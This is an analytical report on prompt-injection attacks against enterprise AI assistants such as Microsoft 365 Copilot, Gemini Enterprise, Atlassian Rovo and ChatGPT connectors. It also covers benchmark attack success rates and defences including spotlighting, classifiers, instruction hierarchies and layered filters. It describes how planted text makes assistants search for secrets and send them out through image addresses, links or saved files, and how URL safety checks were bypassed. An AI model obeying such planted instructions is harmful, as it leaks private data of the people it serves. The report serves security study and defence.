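Microsoft repaired the sandbox on 17 September 2026, the saved-file route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. It made all three repairs on its own servers.

| Attack | Where the instructions were | How the data left | Did the browser send it? | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image request relayed by Teams | Yes | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link the victim clicked | Image request relayed by Bing | Yes | By 4 June 2026 |
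| ReLeak, image | Email | Image request relayed by Bing | Yes | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, saved file | Email | Link that Microsoft's servers followed | No | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, program | Email | Direct connection from the sandbox | No | 17 September 2026 |

Microsoft repaired the sandbox within 50 days of Cato's first report. The image repair took at least 87 days from Cato's last report, even though Microsoft had dealt with a Bing relay only that spring. Starting with the sandbox made sense because data could leave it directly. But employees were exposed to the other two attacks for most of the autumn, with no public warning that might have led a cautious company to restrict Copilot. Attackers could also have learned where to look from such a warning, which is why researchers usually wait for a fix before publishing.

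Microsoft seems to have closed each route that researchers reported. Nobody has shown any of the five attacks working in its original form after its repair. The repairs help somewhat, because an attacker now has to find a new route, which takes skill and time even with help from AI agents.

The repairs did less to keep outside instructions away from internal files. In the summer of 2026, an outside email could still enter the same context as those files, and Copilot could still follow its instructions. Faisal quotes Cato's researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells security products for AI systems, but its three attacks support the complaint. They also support Faisal's observation that each new ability gave data another way to leave. EchoLeak needed only the assistant's ability to display images, while the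 later attacks could also use its ability to save files and run programs. Microsoft is unlikely to remove these features because customers pay for them.

Blocking every route by which data can leave the company would, in principle, prevent theft, though an injected instruction could still distort an answer. But it is hard to find every route. The people who wrote Copilot's content security policy would have had to know about a preview function in Teams and an image search in Bing. To prevent the saved-file attack, someone would also have had to ask what OneDrive does with a new document several minutes after Copilot has finished with it.

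### Did anyone use these attacks?

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft's advisory for SearchLeak lists "No" for exploitation. Cato AI Labs said on 3 December that it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak and no real attacks using it.

Microsoft's statements are stronger evidence than Cato's, because Microsoft can search its own records for suspicious requests from Teams, Bing or OneDrive, while Cato can only say that it hasn't heard of any.

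A customer would find it hard to check whether such an attack had happened. Nexo Causal, which covers digital forensics, suggests that investigators compare the outside emails an employee received with Copilot's answers, its searches of mailboxes and files, and the browser's requests to outside sites. That would be a good start for the image attacks, although the browser's history would show a visit to Bing or Teams, which is normal in an office that uses Microsoft software. In the saved-file attack, the browser wouldn't have contacted the attacker's server even indirectly. The file might still be in OneDrive with the stolen data in its link. If not, the company would need Microsoft's records of which addresses Microsoft's servers had contacted.

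## Do other companies' assistants fail the same way, and has anyone been attacked for real?

Researchers have taken private data from Google's Gemini Enterprise, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Atlassian's Rovo with the same basic method that worked against Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot. None of the published accounts describes a real victim, but this is only mildly reassuring because a company would struggle to notice such a theft.

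### GeminiJack

Gemini Enterprise lets a company's employees search Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs and other connected sources from one place. In December 2025, Noma Security disclosed GeminiJack, an attack on Gemini Enterprise and on Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud service for building search tools.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, the attacker hid instructions in an ordinary-looking document, calendar invitation or email and shared it with or sent it to an employee, who didn't have to open it. In an example Noma gave for SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, the attacker shares a document about budgets, and Gemini retrieves it when any employee asks to see the company's budgets.

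The hidden instructions told Gemini to run its own search for words such as "confidential", "salary" or "API key", and to put the results at the end of an image address on the attacker's server. The employee's browser sent the results to that server when it loaded the image. The employee still got the budget information, so nothing seemed wrong.

Like EchoLeak, GeminiJack let an outsider attack without the employee clicking anything. It also let the attacker choose what to search for, which EchoLeak did not. The employee only had to ask a question related to the planted document, even if the secret was about something else. For example, when an employee asked about budgets, a planted budget document could make Gemini search for emails about a merger.

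Getting the data out was also easier than with Copilot, where Aim Labs had to get past a link filter and then relay the request through Teams. Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, said in TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat* that Google didn't filter the HTML in Gemini's answers, so an image tag could point straight at the attacker's server. Noma got lengthy emails out this way, although it didn't test the maximum size. The Slack demonstration had extracted only one short key, so this is evidence that longer texts can also be sent out in a web address.

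### How far the attack could reach

Gemini Enterprise searches only the data sources that an organisation has connected in advance. According to Noma's researchers, once an administrator connects a source, the system has persistent access to it for every user's queries. A company that had connected Gmail as well as Google Docs would therefore have put its employees' email at risk along with its documents. Each search still covered only what the employee running it could already read, so the same planted text would have exposed far more sensitive information through a finance director's search than through an intern's.

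Each source also gave the attacker another place to plant text. Connecting Gmail and Calendar made private messages searchable, and it let outsiders add text to the material being searched, because strangers can send emails and calendar invitations. TechNadu sensibly recommends reviewing which sources are connected, but the riskiest sources are often the ones employees most want to search.

### What Google changed

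Noma reported the flaw to Google on 6 May 2025, according to TechNadu, or in June, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Google confirmed receipt in August and had fixed the flaw by November. The repair took about five or six months, somewhat longer than Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search interact with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the two products completely, so they no longer share language-model workflows or retrieval. The separation should keep a flaw in one product from affecting the other. It does less to protect Gemini Enterprise itself, which still has to read outsiders' emails to answer questions about them.

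Noma wrote that Google's fix dealt with the "core issue" of the system confusing instructions with content. But Levi told SC Media that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details and that Noma didn't know whether Google had cleaned the retrieved text, changed how the system parsed it or restructured the retrieval. Noma could check that its own attack no longer worked, but it couldn't know whether a differently worded one would. David C's warning that prompt injection may never have a complete fix is a good reason to doubt that Google resolved the core issue.

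### Rovo and the web-search switch

Atlassian makes Jira, where teams track work as "tickets", and Confluence, where they write shared documents. Its assistant, Rovo, searches both, along with connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. On 5 August 2026 PromptArmor, which had broken Slack AI's security two years earlier, published *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*.

In the demonstration, a user uploads a guide to managing a backlog of tasks and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. The guide contains hidden instructions. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as the task requires, but then adds what it finds to a URL on the attacker's website and opens that URL with its tool for reading web pages. The attacker reads the tickets and documents in the website's logs. Rovo doesn't ask the user to approve any of this, and a user who reopens the chat later sees only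 suggested changes to their tickets.

The attacker didn't need the assistant to retrieve the planted text, because the user uploaded the file containing it. PromptArmor says the instructions could also arrive in a customer's support ticket or through a connector. That is probably true, since the text would reach the same model, but the published demonstration used only an uploaded file.

Atlassian lets an organisation turn off web search in Rovo. According to PromptArmor, this removes the search but leaves the tool that opens the results, and the attack still worked with web search off. An administrator could reasonably expect the setting to stop Rovo from contacting outside websites. The Hacker News (2026) treats PromptArmor's result as one company's finding, which nobody has independently reproduced, and adds that Atlassian's page about the setting doesn't specify whether the setting covers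 addresses that Rovo composes and opens by itself.

### Has Atlassian fixed it?

PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It wrote again on 4 June and 29 July, and published after hearing nothing more. As of 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix, and Atlassian doesn't appear to have announced one since.

Atlassian gave SecurityWeek a statement for *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, an article about a different flaw. The company said it was working with customers on "protective controls" and investing in further solutions. It also said an attack requires a user to give Rovo untrusted content containing a prompt injection. That describes the uploaded-file attack better than the flaw in the article, which needed only a click on a link. The statement may therefore be the closest thing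 to a public reply to PromptArmor, but Atlassian didn't promise a fix by any date.

Atlassian compared the attack to phishing and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. This advice is hard to follow because users can't see hidden text and support desks have to accept messages from strangers.

Willison (2025) wrote about that second problem a year earlier, when Cato Networks demonstrated an attack through Atlassian's connector for outside AI applications. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing instructions, and an employee processed it with an AI tool. The tool followed the instructions with the employee's access and could write private data back into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. The data never had to go to an outside website, so a link filter or a content security policy would not have stopped the attack.

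### RovoBlast

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes the flaw in SecurityWeek's article. Like SearchLeak, which Varonis also found, the attack used a link that opened the assistant with the attacker's instructions already in the chat box. The link didn't have to name the victim's organisation, because Atlassian's site sent each user to their own. An attacker could presumably have sent the same link to employees of many companies.

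In a demonstration, the researcher extracted a private API key from Confluence. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July 2026, and the report earned a $6,000 bounty, according to The Hacker News. Neither company said in its disclosure whether the fix affected the uploaded-file route, but PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks later.

Varonis warns that customers cannot fully uninstall Rovo, but administrators can block its features in each supported app, according to The Hacker News's reading of Atlassian's documentation. On a site with several Jira products, Rovo's search and chat remain available until the administrator has blocked them for every one.

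### Two ways past ChatGPT's checks

PromptArmor says the Rovo leak happened because nothing stopped Rovo from opening an address it had put together itself. ChatGPT did have checks on addresses, but researchers got past them twice.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in August 2025, describes an attack on ChatGPT's connectors to services such as Google Drive and SharePoint. The researchers used tiny white text to hide instructions in a document. When a user uploaded the document and asked for a summary, ChatGPT was supposed to follow the hidden instructions instead, searching the user's Google Drive for API keys and putting them in an image address. The researchers added a story about a developer facing a deadline because ChatGPT tends to refuse requests to handle secrets.

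Their first attempt failed because ChatGPT runs a safety check on an image's address before displaying it, and the check rejected the researchers' server. They then stored an image on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which the check accepted. Azure customers can log every request for their files, including any text added to the address, so the keys appeared in the researchers' log. The Copilot attacks had needed a trusted site that would pass data on to the attacker, but here the researchers could collect the data through their own account on the trusted site, which anyone with a credit card can open.

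The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that OpenAI quickly patched this route and that it could carry only small amounts of data, not whole documents. The article also says that an attacker only had to share a document with someone, who didn't need to do anything. In Zenity's published steps, however, the user uploads the file. A shared file could plausibly work too if ChatGPT's search retrieved it, but the user would still have to ask ChatGPT something.

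In September 2025 another security company, Radware, reported further ways to steal data through the connectors. By then ChatGPT opened web addresses only in the exact form it had received them, which is roughly the check that Rovo lacked. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* explains that the attacker supplied a set of complete addresses in advance. ChatGPT opened them unchanged, but in an order that spelled out the secret.

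ZombieAgent illustrates Denning's point that information can flow without anyone copying it. A rule against altered addresses would have stopped the theft of the key from Slack AI, but it can't stop an attack that uses only genuine addresses and sends information through the choice between them. Sending a secret one character at a time is slow, and a monitoring system could detect the series of requests. On 16 December 2025, OpenAI fixed the routes that Radware had reported.

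### The demonstrations compared

| Made public | Product | Who can plant text | What the victim does | How the data leaves | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Slack AI | Anyone with an account in the workspace | Asks a question and clicks a link | Link address | Patched in six days |
| June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Anyone who can email an employee | Asks a question | Image request relayed by Teams | Fixed in about four months |
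| August 2025 | ChatGPT connectors (AgentFlayer) | Anyone whose file the user uploads | Uploads the file and asks for a summary | Image request to a trusted storage service | Patched; Radware's later routes fixed in December 2025 |
| December 2025 | Gemini Enterprise (GeminiJack) | Anyone who can send an email or invitation, or share a document | Asks a related question | Image request straight to the attacker | Fixed in five or six months; Vertex AI Search separated |
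| June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | Not needed: the instructions are in a link | Clicks the link | Image request relayed by Bing | Fixed by 4 June 2026 |
| August 2026 | Rovo (RovoBlast) | Not needed: the instructions are in a link | Clicks the link | Web request by Rovo | Fixed 8 July 2026 |
| August 2026 | Rovo (uploaded file) | Anyone whose file the user uploads | Uploads the file and asks for help with tickets | Page that Rovo opens | No confirmed fix |
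| December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (ReLeak) | Anyone who can email an employee | Makes a request that leads Copilot to search the email | Image request, saved file or program | Fixed September to November 2026 |

Every attack in the table requires the victim to do something, though the publicity often suggests otherwise. PromptArmor calls the Rovo attack "zero-click", but The Hacker News objects that the victim still has to give Rovo the file and make a request. The term fits EchoLeak, GeminiJack and ReLeak better, because an employee could trigger them during normal work. An attacker who relies on uploads first has to get a file to an employee, and companies can at least warn their staff about that.

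ReLeak is the strongest of these cases. It needed only an email, it worked in the summer of 2026 on a product that Microsoft had already fixed twice, and the researchers found three separate ways to get data out.

### What a demonstration can prove

The attacks almost certainly worked. Google told SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate, and vendors repaired the flaws, which suggests they were real. It is much less certain how well the attacks would work against an ordinary company.

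Researchers use their own test data, since taking a stranger's would be a crime. The API keys in Zenity's demonstration, for example, came from a demo Drive account, according to OODA Loop's *A Single Poisoned Document Could Leak Secret Data Via ChatGPT*. A test account may hold only a few files, which would make a planted document easier to retrieve. Chang and colleagues found that their attack failed more often when genuine documents closely matched the question. Such competition matters most for GeminiJack, because a large company might have hundreds of documents about budgets, and the attacker's has to outrank most of them. An uploaded file doesn't have to outrank anything, because the assistant reads it regardless.

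The disclosures also rarely include failure rates. Varonis comes closest, writing that one click was "usually enough" to make Rovo retrieve and summarise sensitive data. Benchmarks such as PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* measure success rates, but they test models on simulated tasks, not these products as customers use them.

The missing numbers matter because an attacker can send the same email to many people. Suppose an attack works on one employee in 20 and the attacker targets 100 employees. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If the attack works on only one employee in 1,000, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A video of one successful attack could come from an attack with either rate. In practice, the outcomes wouldn't be fully independent, since a filter that recognised the email once would probably block every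 copy.

The table also doesn't show which assistant is safest. Security companies have little to announce when they fail to break a product, so they don't publish those attempts. Microsoft has three rows, but Copilot is an obvious target for researchers who want their work noticed, and rivals may have had less scrutiny.

Most of the disclosures come from companies that sell security products. TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution* points out that Noma's own platform promises to "secure and govern your AI and Agents". Varonis ends its account of RovoBlast by offering a demonstration of its products. These commercial interests are a reason to distrust how the companies describe the danger more than what they found. Noma's researchers give no measurement to support their warning that the damage from a single flaw "expands exponentially"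 as assistants gain access to more data. But their account of what Gemini did is specific enough for Google to check, and Google agreed with it.

### None known, or none occurred?

Some headlines describe researchers' attacks as if criminals were already using them. Researchers at Cato AI Labs built the ReLeak attacks and reported them to Microsoft, but the headline of Fadilpašić's article refers to hackers and a "campaign" to steal data from victims. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) evidently covers SearchLeak, whose "attackers" were also security researchers.

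Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to use indirect prompt injection against AI agents. But the public accounts of the eight attacks in the table don't identify any company whose files criminals have stolen through its search assistant.

How much the lack of reported attacks tells us depends on who would have noticed them. The Hacker News notes that neither Rovo disclosure reports evidence of real attacks, but that this doesn't establish that none took place. On 8 August it also searched the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and found neither Rovo flaw there. That search was very unlikely to find them, because CISA lists flaws by CVE number and neither Rovo flaw has one.

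A victim would also have trouble noticing an attack. Varonis explains that the assistant acts under the employee's identity, so an attack looks much like normal use in the logs. An assistant that reads 40 Confluence pages for an attacker leaves roughly the same record as one that reads them for a project summary. The request that sends the data out may be easier to spot, depending on the attack. In GeminiJack, the employee's browser contacted the attacker's server directly, so a company that records its employees' web traffic might find an unfamiliar site there. In the ChatGPT attack, the request went to Azure, which many companies use every day. When Rovo opens a page, the request probably comes from Atlassian's servers, so the customer's network may have no record of it.

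The lack of reported thefts could be weak evidence that none have happened. If companies detected and reported one such theft in 50, the chance that 30 thefts would all go unreported would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Nobody knows the real detection rate, though it is surely higher where a vendor has searched its own records.

There are also good reasons why real attacks might be rare. Criminals can still steal passwords with ordinary phishing, which gives them direct access to an account and doesn't depend on what an employee asks an assistant. Researchers reported most of these flaws privately, and vendors had usually fixed them before the details became public.

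The uploaded-file attack on Rovo is an exception, because its description became public while the attack apparently still worked. If criminals have copied any of these attacks, Rovo is a likely place to find the evidence. Atlassian could search its records for outside addresses that Rovo opened with text from tickets or documents attached, but it didn't mention doing so in its statement to SecurityWeek.

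## How often do models obey planted text, and can filters or training stop them?

The attacks on Copilot, Gemini Enterprise and Rovo showed that planted text can work, but gave little idea of how often it does. Benchmarks run many attacks against many models and report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack achieved its goal. In one 2026 benchmark, this rate ranged from 2.4% for the most resistant model to 91.4% for the least. Newer models generally resist planted text better than older ones, and filters help further. But researchers who adapt their attacks to a particular filter or training method have usually beaten it.

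### Attacks during office work

PromptArmor's benchmark, FrontierBreach, tests AI agents on workplace tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic assignments that OpenAI published in 2025. One task might be to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. An automated process adds hostile content based on attacks that PromptArmor's researchers discovered. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and tampering with systems.

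PromptArmor checks the results with what it calls "deterministic verification". This usually means a program looks for a definite sign that the attack worked, such as a secret arriving at the attacker's server, instead of relying on another language model to grade the result.

Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the original 21 models. That average evidently excludes Gemini 4 Carbon, which resisted attacks best of the 22 models now listed. Including it would lower the average to 33.4%.

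| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

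The average matters less to a company than the result for the model in its own assistant. Newer models usually did better. OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% with GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's fell from 91.4% to 33.3% between two versions of Grok. But the rate for Moonshot, a Chinese company, rose from 31.4% with Kimi K3 to 50.0% with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is more than the margins of error can explain. So a vendor could make its assistant easier to attack by upgrading the model.

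The published margins of error may be too narrow. Every percentage on the list matches a whole number of successes out of 210, so PromptArmor probably ran each model 210 times, perhaps on 42 test cases five times each. The margins are about the size expected for 210 unrelated tests, but repeated runs of the same case provide less information than runs of different cases. With five runs per case, Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% would represent only five successes, which could all have come from a single test case.

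FrontierBreach also tests agents on long tasks, not search alone. An agent that can run programs can do harm in more ways than an assistant that only finds documents and displays answers. In enterprise search, the search system also has to retrieve the planted text before the model can follow it. The rates therefore indicate how well models resist planted text, but not how many attacks on a search assistant would succeed.

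PromptArmor sells security services and advertises FrontierBreach as having the highest attack success rates on leading models, so it has a commercial reason to look for attacks that work. Selecting such attacks is reasonable for a security test, since real attackers would also choose their best ones, but it means the results don't describe a typical attack.

### What the AI companies report

AI companies publish some of their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test of the company's office-work agent, Claude Cowork, as it uses a web browser. The test has 110 scenarios in which the model always encounters planted text, and the attacker gets 10 attempts at each. Without the usual safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded, compared with 6.04% for the earlier Claude Fable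 5.

Most of the 29 successes were against older models. When its safety systems flag a request, Fable 5.1 sometimes hands it to another model, and 20 of the successful attacks were against one such model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 handled 11% of attempts, and roughly one in six of those succeeded. Where no other model took over, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The scenarios that triggered the switch may have been harder, so the older model may not account for the whole difference. Still, handing off flagged requests, which is meant to prevent a different kind of misuse, seems to have made prompt injection easier.

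None of the 1,100 attempts succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. These safeguards look for injected instructions and use a classifier to approve or block the agent's actions. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But attempts at the same scenario tend to turn out alike, and treating each scenario as a single test raises that upper limit to about 2.7%. Testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they weren't tailored to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards.

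Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Comparing companies is harder because they publish different tests. In spring 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of use, including browsers and coding. OpenAI published a single score for connectors, based on known attacks, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's test is the closest of these to enterprise search, but known attacks are the ones a company is most likely to have trained its model to resist. A company that publishes no test may still have strong models. Google's Gemini 4 models have the two best scores on FrontierBreach.

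### Why the same model gets different scores

Prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 5 have produced at least four different results. The model stopped every attack in one set of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. In Anthropic's later browser test, without safeguards, 2.09% of individual attempts succeeded. On FrontierBreach, the attack success rate was 10.0%.

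The tests used different tasks, attacks and safeguards, so all four results could be correct. But the headline that Opus 5 had "solved" the problem in browsers was premature.

Results from other vendors can look much worse. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 hostile scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Their employer, Alice, sells AI safety services, so it also benefits from alarming results. The test dates from August, before Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, and it may define failure differently.

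The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of model, so a company that tests only an older technique could badly underestimate its risk. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, May 2026) tested two kinds of planted text on a ChatGPT chatbot without any access to its inner workings. The user asked for a summary of a web page, and text planted on the page was meant to make the chatbot do something else. An older technique worked in 4 of 136 attempts (3%), while the paper's new technique worked in 121 of 168 (72%).

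The 72% measures how often the attack took over the chatbot's task, not how often it stole data. In a separate demonstration, Yang and colleagues got ChatGPT to send a fictitious person's date of birth to their server, but they didn't measure how often this worked. Their attack depended on guessing what the user would ask, which is easy for requests like "summarise this page" but harder in enterprise search. They used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, which later models have replaced.

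### If the attacker tries 50 times

A success rate of 2.4% may sound low, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 2.4%, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.976⁵⁰, or about 70%. Across PromptArmor's margin of error for that rate, 0.2% to 4.6%, the chance ranges from about 10% to about 91%. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 10%, it is over 99%.

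But real attempts are rarely independent. Copies of one email sent to employees of the same company go through the same filter and model, so they will probably all fail or all succeed.

Suppose an attack works every time at 2.4% of companies and never works at the others. Trying it 50 times on one company still gives a 2.4% chance of success, while trying it once on each of 50 randomly chosen companies gives about a 70% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts therefore help a criminal who will take anyone's data more than a spy who wants one company's files.

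Results for Anthropic's models show how far the formula can be from the measured result. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for an older model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface. The Fable 5.1 result in the table comes from Anthropic's browser test, in which at least one attempt succeeded in 10 of the 110 scenarios.

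| Model, without extra safeguards where specified | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, without safeguards | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9.1% |

In every row, the measured risk is lower than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts a risk of about 79% after eight independent attempts, but it took 200 real attempts to reach that level. Repeated attempts still clearly increased the risk. Safeguards lowered the risk for Opus 4.6 only to 57.1% after 200 attempts, though none of the 200 attempts succeeded against the same model in a more restricted coding environment.

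Attempts can also depend on each other when an attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt, as Cato's researchers did with AI agents when they attacked Copilot. The formula would then underestimate the danger.

### Marking retrieved text as data

One defence is to mark the retrieved passages so the model can tell them apart from instructions, a technique Microsoft researchers named spotlighting in 2024. A developer can put markers around each passage, insert an unusual character between its words, or encode the whole passage. The developer then explains the marking in the system's instructions and tells the model to use the marked text only as information. This takes little work and doesn't require retraining the model.

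Marking passages works only if the model follows the marks, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style could outweigh its tag. An attacker who knows the markers can also imitate them, making a passage seem to end early and the attacker's instructions seem to come from someone else. Developers can make this harder by choosing new markers for every question. Encoding the passage is harder to imitate, but a weaker model may then misread the document.

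In June 2026, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues measured a version of this defence in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. They labelled each part of the context by source, told the model which sources to obey, and scanned retrieved chunks for familiar attack phrases. On its own, this defence lowered the attack success rate from 71.4% to 51.8%. Some of this modest improvement may have come from the scanner rather than the labels.

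Their system also ranks retrieved documents above the user. In enterprise search, this would be a mistake, because a stranger's email would outrank the employee who asked the question. The ranking could make sense for a public customer-service chatbot, where the user may be hostile and the company wrote most of the documents.

### Screening text with a classifier

A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that estimates how likely a text is to contain an attack. The system blocks or flags anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

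Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to screen users' questions. At the threshold they chose, it caught 72.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5.1% of harmless questions. But like Slack's content filters, a classifier that reads only the question misses text planted in a document. An enterprise assistant also needs to screen what it retrieves, which is harder. EchoLeak, for example, got past Microsoft's classifier with an email that sounded like ordinary business.

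False alarms soon become a nuisance. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of questions, an employee who asks 20 questions a day will lose one answer a day on average. Because attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms the security team sees will be false. If employees ask 10,000 questions a day and one of them retrieves planted text, the filter will raise about 500 false alarms and at most one real one. The team would be tempted to ignore the alarms or raise the threshold, and either would help an attacker.

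A classifier learns from examples of past attacks, so it can miss a new attack that is worded differently. Developers can retrain it on the new wording, but only if somebody notices the attack.

### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model to give some sources priority over others. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from documents or websites comes last. Developers train the model on examples where these sources conflict, such as a web page that tells the model to ignore the user's question, and reward it for following the higher-ranked source.

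Training has an advantage over marking because the model learns from examples how to apply the ranks, instead of only being given a description of them. It still needs marks to show the model where each text came from. But training only makes the model more likely to follow the ranks, and it may fail on an attack unlike its examples. The conflict between instructions can also be hard to recognise. In the Slack attack, the planted message looked like an answer to the user's question, so following it might have seemed helpful.

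Training can also go too far, because a model that ignored every instruction in a document couldn't fill in a form or follow a template for an employee. The model therefore has to decide whether the user would want it to follow a given instruction, and an attacker can try to influence that decision.

AI companies rarely reveal how much of their improvement comes from training. Anthropic's browser test gives some indication, because the attacks' success rate fell by more than half from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 even with the outside safeguards switched off. Smaller models are improving too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress with Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. This matters for enterprise search because a vendor may choose a cheap model to answer many simple questions.

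### Combining the defences

Because each defence misses different attacks, developers often use several. Ahmed and colleagues combined three layers: screening the user's question, labelling and scanning the retrieved text, and checking the answer before the user sees it. They tested the system on a simulated customer-support chatbot with 500 documents, running it on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The layers lowered the average attack success rate across the models from 71.4% to 11.3%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely available set of filters, lowered it to 35.1%.

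Ahmed and colleagues' results contradict their claim that the layers achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. Used alone, the layers lowered the rate by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, a total of 79.6, while the complete system lowered it by 60.1. Adding percentage points is a poor way to judge the combination anyway, because the total exceeds the 71.4 points available to remove.

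A fairer comparison assumes that each layer lets through the same share of attacks whether or not the others are present. The expected rate is then:

71.4% × (44.2 / 71.4) × (51.8 / 71.4) × (38.6 / 71.4) ≈ 17.3%

The measured 11.3% is better than that, so the layers do seem to complement one another.

The system's reported drawbacks are small. It wrongly blocked or altered 4.8% of harmless questions and typically added 61 milliseconds to an answer. Answer quality, scored by comparison with answers written by a person, fell from 0.91 to 0.89. This score excludes answers that users never received.

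The complete system's false-alarm rate looks too low. The first layer alone wrongly blocked 5.1% of harmless questions, and it screens every question before the other layers act. Later layers shouldn't unblock those questions, so the complete system's rate should be at least 5.1%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the second layer leaving fewer attacks for the third to handle, but harmless questions contain no attacks. The harmless questions were also about customer support, and company email, with its many requests and deadlines, might trigger more false alarms.

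Other features of the test make its results hard to apply to enterprise search. Only 100 of the 284 attacks in the final test used retrieved documents, and the rest came from the user. The check for stolen data was whether an answer resembled the chatbot's system instructions, so it might have missed planted text that put a password in a link.

The models were also old by 2026. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that a stronger model makes little difference, because without any defences GPT-4o did only slightly better than the two small models. FrontierBreach gives good reason to doubt this, since its results range from 2.4% to 91.4% depending on the model.

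Of the 32 attacks that got through all three layers, 12 used wording that the question filter didn't recognise. Another eight were documents that made a mild suggestion rather than giving an obvious order. An attacker could learn from both groups, but Ahmed and colleagues fixed the attacks in advance, so the test didn't account for this.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks shows how well a defence handles what people have already tried. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, instead adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

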